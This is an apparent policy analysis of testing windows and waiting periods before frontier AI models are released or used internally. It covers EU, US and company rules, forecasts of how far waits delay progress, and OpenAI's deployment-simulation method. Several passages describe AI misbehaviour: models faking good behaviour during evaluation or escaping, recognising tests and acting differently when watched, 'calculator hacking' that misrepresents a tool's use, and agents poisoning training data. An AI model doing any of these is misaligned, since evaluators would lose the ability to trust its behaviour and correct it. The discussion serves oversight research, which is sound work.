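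The argument is that testing a model just before public deployment may be too late, even if the disaster it could cause would only happen after deployment. In this scenario, a company first uses a model only internally, to do AI research. That model helps build a more capable successor, which may help build another, and eventually the company releases a model that is able to take over. The earlier model has already shaped its successors' goals during the internal research. By the time evaluators examine the final model, it may be able to fake good behaviour, win the political fight over its own release or escape.

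Delaying public release does nothing about that earlier stage. It also means that people outside the company spend longer with weaker models than its staff have. Outside researchers can't study the strongest systems, and governments and voters don't see what is coming. Giving selected partners access helps a little but, according to the note, misses most of the benefit of public release.

The main example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because of its hacking ability. AI Futures Notes tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because a model at that level posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But the risk of a wave of attacks on hospitals or banks would be a good reason for a delay even if the attacks fell far short of a global catastrophe, so the note's threshold for delay is rather high.

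The note concedes that a delay probably reduces the danger of misuse by people in the short term, but describes its effect over the following few years as uncertain and its long-run effect as likely to be harmful. Biology may favour attackers more than hacking does, although refusals in biology do less damage to defenders. The note also concedes that the best policy against misuse might be a permanent lag, with defenders always having better models than the public. This would require discipline and cost a lot, and would leave society less prepared if a much stronger model were ever released.

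The note calls faster AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Rival developers can use a public model to automate their own research, or train on its outputs. This speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. The note says the benefits of release still outweigh this, but only as a guess made with little confidence.

### How much outsiders can see

By November 2026, Brinton had roughly measured the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models in *If it's not safe for the public*, using a METR chart that compares them on a capability index. The gap averaged about 5 points from late February to late September, or 5.4 if the period of Fable 5's withdrawal is included. The government's hold widened the average gap, as the argument against holds predicts, though these figures cover only one company.

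The chart comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

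If the pace has doubled, a two-month hold now leaves the public about as far behind as a four-month hold used to. A rule that sets a fixed number of days therefore leaves the public further behind as the pace increases.

The assessment also shows how little an outside evaluator can share. METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help competitors move faster, which is a legitimate concern in a race. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and share its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to take the reasoning largely on trust, whereas they could test a public model themselves.

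### What a delay can buy

Supporters of holds can reply that software makers need time to find and fix flaws before attackers learn of them. Anthropic's partners spent the spring of 2026 using Mythos Preview to do this. The benefit depends on who gets early access. The maintainer of a small open-source library may have as much to repair as a large company but is less likely to be among the first partners.

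The head start also shrinks if other developers catch up. While Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI was building GPT-5.6, which it described as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. One company's hold can delay attackers only until another company releases something similar. A hold that applies to every developer avoids this problem, but a government would have to enforce it.

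A hold can also cover internal use, which makes the main objection to it much weaker. The order against Fable 5 accidentally restricted some internal use, because Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals lost access too. Their colleagues could still use the model, so the company had a model that the public lacked. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may go further and apply to models that a company never releases.

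The AI Futures Notes piece accepts almost all of this reply. It even suggests that delaying public release might be worthwhile as a first step towards delaying development, provided supporters of the delay admit that this is their aim.

### Research only with public models

Brinton proposes closing the gap by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. He doesn't think this would control the pace of AI by itself, but the rule is simple, companies would keep their revenue, and the United States could keep its lead over China. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a version that requires a minimum period of public use before companies can use a model internally.

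Patel expects the gap to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model requires filters, interfaces, legal work and agreements with cloud companies, all of which distract from research. A leading company may decide that reaching superintelligence first is worth more than selling the current model. If each release threatens more jobs, keeping models private will also look safer politically.

Patel responds to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such a model is even more dangerous when it is building its successor. He thinks the problems of public release are a subset of those of using a model for research. If a company's monitors can't catch a user making a weapon, he reasons, the company can't trust them to catch a group of AI agents poisoning training data.

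This argument is persuasive about monitoring but overstated as a general rule. A model that wouldn't sabotage its developers' work can still give a stranger dangerous answers after a clever prompt. The company's researchers aren't seeking help with a bioweapon, and a filter that blocks such requests doesn't prevent sabotage. Misuse and sabotage need partly different protections, so a model could be ready for use inside the company before it is ready for the public, or the reverse.

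Today a company can use a new model for its own research while evaluators test it for public release. Under Brinton's rule, each extra day of testing would be a day without the company's best research tool. That would reduce the harm of internal use during a long evaluation, but it would give the company a much stronger reason to hurry the evaluators.

Much would depend on what counts as the same model. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable was public, although Fable has stronger safeguards and might refuse to do AI research at all. If it did refuse, outsiders could study the public version's general behaviour but not how it does AI research, the work that makes the internal version most worrying.

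## Laws and proposals that set a number of days

Current rules and proposals set periods from 10 days to about nine months, and no company is legally required to follow any of them. A waiting-period plan by annawang starts at 10 days, while the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests about nine months. The proposal with the most influence behind it comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggested 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

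The numbers of days are hard to compare because they have different purposes. The European number gives testers time, the US number limits how long the government can study a model before others get it, and most of the rest stop a company from using a new model to build the next one.

| Rule | Form | Length | When the clock starts | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Minimum window, given as an example | 20 business days | Not specified | Release on the EU market |
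| US Executive Order 14409 | Maximum window, voluntary | 30 days | When the government gets access | Release to other trusted partners |
| Amodei's proposed law | Waiting period | 60–90 days at first | After training | Use in improving future frontier models |
| Anthropic's own rule | Waiting period | 14 days | After training | Research aimed at improving future models |
| annawang's proposed law | Waiting period, meant for testing | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When an auditor receives the checkpoint's hash | All internal use except safety testing |
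| AI Futures Project's proposed law | Waiting period | About 9 months | After training | Conducting or assisting AI research |

### Europe's 20 business days

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise their evaluation teams enough time to "design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The safety chapter, written by groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired, says as an example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. Systemic risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. Because the 20 days are an example, a company can test for less time and still follow the code.

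A company could probably defend allowing 12 days for a familiar automated test. It would have more trouble defending 12 days for a new method, and even 20 might be too few for a very new one.

The appendix doesn't specify when the 20 days begin. Time spent designing and debugging tests counts, so a team could spend ten days building a test with an older model and ten more running it on the new one. On that reading, METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 could have met the European example if METR had prepared for two weeks beforehand. The reading is reasonable because preparation is real work, but it leaves evaluators with fewer than 20 days on the new model.

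Companies that sign must also bring in outside evaluators and give them adequate time on the same terms, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the company already treats as safe. The company compares the two models separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and the company knows of no other difference that would raise the risk. The company can ignore small gains in ability that add nothing material to the risk. A record-breaking model will rarely qualify for every risk, but if it is much better at coding and no better at biology, the company might be able to skip the outside biology tests.

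The older model in this comparison can qualify without having passed the full assessment if it was on the market before the code came out, the company knows it well, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the older model later no longer counts as safe, the company has six months to find another model for the comparison or complete the tests it skipped. At the current pace of releases, a successor may have replaced the newer model by then.

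The other exception applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a search by public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company can run the call while the model is still in training, so the search needn't cause a delay.

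A company must complete the full assessment before it places the model on the EU market. Before then, it commits to lighter tests at trigger points that it defines and justifies itself, and these tests don't have to meet the standard that includes the 20 days. A company could therefore follow the code and still let its staff use a model for months after running only automated tests.

If the full assessment finds an unacceptable risk, the company adds protections and assesses the model again from the first step, reusing any earlier work that still holds. The appendix sets no separate number of days for this second assessment, even if the company has already used its 20 days. Repaired safeguards can fail as quickly as the originals, as UK AISI showed with GPT-5.6.

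Signing the code is voluntary, and following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. A company could give its testers 20 days and still break the Act, or refuse to sign and demonstrate compliance another way. In practice, the 20-day figure probably works as a benchmark. If a signatory gave its evaluators a week, the AI Office could ask why its case was unusual.

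The code sets much firmer deadlines for paperwork, none of them qualified by "appropriate for most". A company must confirm its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks, no later than four weeks after it notifies the European Commission that the model falls under the rules, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. It must then give the AI Office the framework within five business days.

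### Washington's 30 days

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets a maximum instead. It lets a developer give the government access for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get the model. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is nearly the same length as the European example of a minimum. A developer could satisfy both with one four-week window, although the US government would test mainly for hacking ability and the European tests must cover every systemic risk.

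WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes the steps for giving the government early access. A developer and the government first discuss whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". National security agencies lead this assessment using classified benchmarks, so outsiders can't work out which models qualify. If the model is covered, the developer may offer the government access, with protections for its trade secrets. The government may also choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

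Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the order as encouraging developers to grant "30 days of pre-release model access", omitting the words "up to". Because the order includes those words, five days would be enough. WilmerHale advises clients that they will have to negotiate the length of any window carefully, among other terms.

An earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day window, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That would have given the government about 64 working days with a model, roughly three times as many as the signed order allows. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) says Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Politico published the draft the next day. BGR expected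 some people to disagree with the signed order's 30 days but called the voluntary scheme "a workable starting point".

The order doesn't let the government veto a release or require a licence. Developers decide when to release, so a bad test result can lead only to a discussion. But the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 away from its users. The 30-day limit applies only to the voluntary scheme, so it didn't protect Anthropic from that decision. A developer that has completed its 30 days therefore can't assume that the government won't restrict its model.

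Most details of how the scheme counts its days are secret. The administration reportedly finalised the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's wider efforts on AI but says the framework "must be public". Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the count pauses when a developer supplies a new checkpoint, or what happens if the agencies need more time.

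### Rules about reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a testing period, so a company could assess a model for a day and comply as long as it reported the assessment honestly.

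SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reporting rules like these are easier to enforce than a testing period because the state can compare the date an incident was discovered with the date the report arrived. They also avoid setting one testing period for very different models. Their weakness is that published reports often don't show how long anyone tested the model. Requiring the start and end dates of each evaluation would take developers almost no effort and would fill many of the gaps in the record of testing windows.

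The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company could improve all of these without giving testers an extra day with any model.

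### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He points out that the term covers a wide range of activities. Companies have long used models to write code that filters training data, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human taking part in the work or understanding it. He thinks this may become possible soon and that no company should do it.

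Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period before anyone could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could "increase it substantially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The wait restricts only that one use. Under this rule alone, customers could have the model on the first day, and the company's staff could use it to write contracts or answer support requests. Allowing these other uses makes sense for a speed limit, though it would be odd for a rule about testing.

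Amodei's outline uses a fixed period to control the pace. He deals with testing in separate principles, and the passages Lifland quotes give no number of days for it. Government agencies or third parties licensed by the government would have to test frontier models, and companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block a release or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk, through "a well-defined administrative process".

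Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power but doubts that a good process can remove contested judgement calls. He argues that the science of risk assessment isn't good enough yet, so officials and companies will disagree about which risks are unacceptable. The fixed wait at least doesn't require anyone to agree about the danger before it starts.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If states could also lengthen the waiting period, a company might have to follow the longest wait in any state where it does research.

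### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models. Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this is much less than Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The difference could also have a more charitable explanation, which is that a law would hold back every American company equally, while a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei wrote that even six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading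 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The 14-day period is longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, but it restricts less, because staff can use a model for everything except research to improve future models. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve future ones.

The same essay announced two holds with no fixed end date. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic itself judges when each condition is met. It has already used the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though Amodei wrote that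 no incident had prompted the delay.

Lotz reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day by proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A limit on capability doesn't require a fixed number of days, but someone has to measure the capability, which is difficult because tests may not elicit everything a model can do.

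### Starting the clock with a hash

"After training" is an imprecise starting point for a waiting period, because developers continue to adjust a model after its main training run to make it more useful or better behaved. If the period starts when that run ends, the model may change before the period is over. Restarting the period after every adjustment would avoid this, but the period might then never end.

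In annawang's design, the wait starts on the day the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so the auditor can later verify that the developer is using the same version. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model to do this, so there is no extra copy for thieves to steal.

A legislature would first set the wait at 10 calendar days and might raise it in steps to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find. These problems can arise, for example, when many copies work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model keeps memories between tasks. Ten calendar days include only six to eight weekdays, which isn't much time to study any of these.

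During the wait, the company could keep training the checkpoint's own weights, since that doesn't count as internal use. annawang gives two reasons for not also blocking the training of the next checkpoint. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped their work. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the pause, so capabilities could jump when training resumed.

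The waiting rule covers a whole model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait, so a company can't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Suppose a gain of five points on some capability index counts as substantial, and a company improves its model by three points at a time. If the auditor compared each version only with the one before, no version would ever have to wait. Because the auditor instead compares each version with the last model that completed a wait, the second version is six points ahead and has to wait. Models below an absolute capability floor are exempt because they are too weak to matter, and companies that wrongly claim a model isn't covered face a penalty.

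In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage, and the developer might have just trained a version that could counter it. The body that set the rule would then have to confirm or revoke the exception.

A company could considerably soften the effect of the ten-day wait by filing checkpoints often. If it filed one daily, one would clear each day after the first ten, and the company could work without pausing, using a model ten days behind its newest. The delay would still leave some time for a warning to arrive. But testers would have ten checkpoints to examine at once, and would probably look closely at only one or two.

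In the AI Futures Project's version, the lag would be much longer. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Auditors would have to review what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice.

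With a nine-month wait, most models would probably reach the public before their makers could use them for research. Unlike Brinton's rule, which requires public release, the wait would not force anyone to release a dangerous model.

The AI Futures Project also considered a limit on risk instead of a fixed wait. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government might require it to stay below, say, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Unlike a fixed wait, this would reward companies for using slower but safer methods. It would also push a company to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving, whereas a fixed wait would end regardless of what the company found.

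The group objects to its own idea because such judgements are open to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. It couldn't do that with a computing limit that applied equally to everyone. The same reasoning favours a fixed waiting period. After the dispute over Fable 5, companies may accept some loss of flexibility for that protection.

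### How far a wait would delay AI

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over AI research. Lifland had published estimates from the group's own modelling a day earlier.

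| Measure | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | – | – |
| 60–90-day wait | – | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The two sets of estimates are similar, but they come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Lifland's figures are medians and are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so its effect could be smaller.

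Gould and Bostock explain why the delay is so modest. During a wait, research carries on with the best model that has already cleared, and that model is only slightly behind. If a new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs about

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

days of progress, provided the next model isn't finished before the wait ends. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs seven days. If it would add only 10%, even a 60-day wait costs between five and six days. The total can still exceed the length of one wait, because the loss recurs with each generation. Four 14-day waits at double speed would cost 28 days. This is a much cruder calculation than the one behind the published estimates, but it shows why the gap between successive models matters as much as the number in the rule.

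In his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". The 126 days are about a third of a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or just under two days for each extra day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, a one-year delay would take a wait of roughly six months. This extrapolation is too rough to give an exact figure, but it suggests that a 90-day wait would fall well short of a one-year delay.

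A rule's effect can depend more on what it blocks than on how long it lasts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait is a third as long, but in his model it has several times the effect, partly because it would apply again to every new AI model.

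### Slowing down and making time to test

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Slower progress would give researchers across the field more months to build better tests and monitoring before the next generation of models arrives. An evaluator testing a particular model instead needs access to that model before anyone makes a decision about it.

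A rule that gives evaluators time doesn't necessarily slow research, and vice versa. Europe's 20 business days give evaluators time but barely slow research, because the company can use the model internally while the evaluators work. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would slow research, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to test the model during that time. His separate testing principle would have to require it.

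Anthropic's promised 14 days include ten working days, as many as METR had with Mythos 5.1. Outside evaluators would get all ten only if they received the model on the first day, but Anthropic could give them access on day 12 and still keep its promise.

annawang's design comes closest to doing both jobs, because safety testing is the only thing a company may do with a waiting checkpoint apart from training it further. Even there, the hash proves only that ten days have passed. A developer short of staff could leave the checkpoint untouched for nine of them. An auditor who also received a log of the tests could see the difference.

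The two aims, slowing AI down and improving testing, also call for different lengths. In Gould and Bostock's results, each extra day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days, at least up to day 60. Testers usually find less each week with the tests they have, so day 60 is much less useful to them than day 5 unless an early result has given them something new to investigate. A legislator who chose a 90-day wait to slow AI down could still leave the testing period at 20 business days. One who wanted better testing might gain more by guaranteeing testers access on the first day than by adding a third month.

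## Combining a fixed window with continuing investigation

A company can fix the date of its release decision without leaving all its testing to the last few days. It can start testing during training, leave a margin for abilities that testers miss, or gather more evidence in the same few days. It can also agree in advance which findings would change the date, or release the model in stages and keep investigating.

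### Testing during training

In checkpoint testing, a developer runs the same tests on successive checkpoints and projects the trend to the finished model. Suppose the trend predicts a score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks. If the final model scores 42%, the forecast was close and testers can move on. If it scores 60%, something changed late in training, and testers can use their remaining days to investigate it.

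Early testing also gives evaluators time to prepare. METR's tasks turned out to be too easy for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and METR didn't have time to build harder ones. Testing a checkpoint from two months earlier might have exposed the problem soon enough to fix it.

In January 2025 METR argued that testing a model just before public release is necessary but comes too late to be sufficient. One reason is that once a model exists, somebody can steal its weights, even if the company cuts off public access and stops its own staff from using it. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build models that their protections couldn't handle. It pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone uses their results.

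The trend across checkpoints can be misleading. OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's score on METR's agent tasks about sixfold. Testers who looked only at early checkpoints would have missed that jump unless they had first given each checkpoint some of the same training. Developers also tend to finish their filters shortly before launch, so nobody can test the complete product early.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview this way, and companies that sign the European code promise to run lighter tests at trigger points before the full assessment. Outside evaluators have usually received their first checkpoint no more than a few weeks before release.

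### Setting the alarm below the dangerous level

A safety margin, like the buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed, allows for abilities that appear after testing stops. The developer estimates how much the model could improve before the next round of tests, through more training or better prompts and tools, and sets its warning threshold that far below the dangerous level of capability.

Google DeepMind (2025) uses "early-warning evaluations" for this and applies protections before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the addition an improvement but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

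An early version of Anthropic's policy had a sixfold margin in model scale. How long this margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an example in which "effective" scale, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, grows ninefold in a year. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow 81-fold in a year. The table applies both rates to the sixfold margin.

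| Growth in a year | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Sixfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | About 10 months |
| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times | About 5 months |

At the slower rate, a developer that tests every six months still has a twofold margin at the next tests, but at the faster rate the margin runs out a month before them. The faster rate is plausible, since METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

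Better tools could use up the margin even if training stopped. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so one such enhancement could use up nearly all of a sixfold margin.

### From testing intervals to Risk Reports

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to repeat its evaluations every three months and to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. The extra days had let its teams improve how they elicited the model's capabilities, and the company lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work.

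Developers rarely describe how a deadline affected their own tests, although Anthropic had a missed deadline to explain. The same disclosure undermined the case for the sixfold margin. In one area, the evaluations weren't designed to establish that the margin existed, because Anthropic's methods couldn't predict it with confidence, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step.

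Margins also create an incentive problem. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have obliged the company to adopt very costly protections or even pause. The company therefore had a reason not to make that declaration. A wider margin strengthens that reason because the company would have to adopt the protections or pause sooner.

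In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to rely more on publishing its reasoning, in place of the old thresholds and their fixed consequences. It also dropped the language that implied it would pause. This change particularly worried Williams and Freund, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they were less concerned than other people, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely and the old policy had an escape clause.

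Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all the company's public models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also reviews the decisions it has made since the last report to use these riskier models internally, and assesses whether they still look reasonable.

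Two events call for an extra analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those models do. In that case Anthropic has to publish within 30 days of the finding, but staff could have been using the model for much longer than that before outsiders read about it.

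Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. It promises an external review in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The second is when the trust that helps govern the company requests one. Williams and Freund think the reports add real transparency but still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

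### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can also learn more in a short window by choosing more informative tests. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on four releases of GPT-5 models.

The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. It cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, old or new, the developer sets a grading procedure and uses it to count how often the misbehaviour occurs, which gives a forecast for real use. After release, it applies the same procedure to real conversations to check the forecast.

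This takes little calendar time because computers can generate the replies in parallel. It also avoids much of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. The table compares GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in replayed conversations and in conventional tests.

| Sign that the model recognises a test | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the conversation a test when asked separately | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
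| Reasons about how it is overseen or judged | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| Writes in its reasoning that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |

In the best-known result, the method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). All 13 concerned forbidden content, and in each the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Predictions based on a conventional set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the same 13 cases. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked, the method's accuracy was 84%. Because 13 cases is a small sample, the true accuracy behind the 92% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were independent.

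Forecasts of the actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts before it looked at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release. In 11 of 20 categories, the forecasts beat a guess that nothing would change, but they weren't better overall. They did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones that mattered most.

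The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many, because the replay didn't reproduce the real product closely enough. Without that mismatch, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could probably fix much of the problem.

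The same behaviour is also the best evidence that the method can discover something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI later ran the audit on simulated conversations for that model and found the behaviour, so the company could have known about it before release. But this is only one example, the fault was fairly common, and OpenAI already knew about it when it ran the audit.

Agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the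 real one. It picked wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% that would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the model imitating the tools didn't have these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

Simulations can still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Simulations can also miss new abilities. People who talk to an old model mostly ask for things it might manage, so their conversations may never require a skill that only the new model has. For the same reason, replaying ordinary chats is a poor test of what a determined attacker could achieve.

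Companies usually can't share users' private conversations with outside evaluators, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An evaluator with only a few days could use them to decide where to look first, but they're too inaccurate to support a release decision.

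### Windows that lengthen when the findings require it

An extension trigger is a finding that adds time to a fixed testing window. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluators agree on the triggers and write down each one, along with the number of extra days it adds and the work to do in them. They check the triggers on the original end date. If none applies, testing ends on schedule.

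| Finding at the end of the window | How to use the extra time | What would waste it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores still rise with the token budget | Try larger budgets and better tools | Repeating attempts at the old budget |
| The model behaves differently when it suspects a test | Build more realistic tests | Running more of the tests it recognises |
| Testers are still finding new kinds of misbehaviour | Try more varied situations | Rewording the same prompts |
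| The developer has just repaired a safeguard | Attack the repaired version | Checking only that the old attack fails |

Triggers that are too sensitive will extend every testing window. All ten models in UK AISI's short hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, so a rule that extends testing whenever scores are rising would have extended it for all of them. It makes more sense to extend testing only if further improvement could change the deployment decision.

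Suppose a model scores 40% at 50 million tokens, gains five points with each doubling, and would need stronger safeguards at 60%. If the trend continues, it will reach 60% after four doublings, at 800 million tokens. UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens, so an attempt at 800 million might cost around $160. A criminal could easily afford that, so extending the test is worthwhile. If the threshold were 90%, reaching it would take ten doublings and roughly $10,000 per attempt, and the case for waiting would be weaker.

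A trigger based on the model recognising tests needs similar care. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified almost every conventional test as a test, so recognition alone would always trigger an extension. A better trigger would be a difference in behaviour, such as the model deceiving users several times as often in replayed conversations as in tests.

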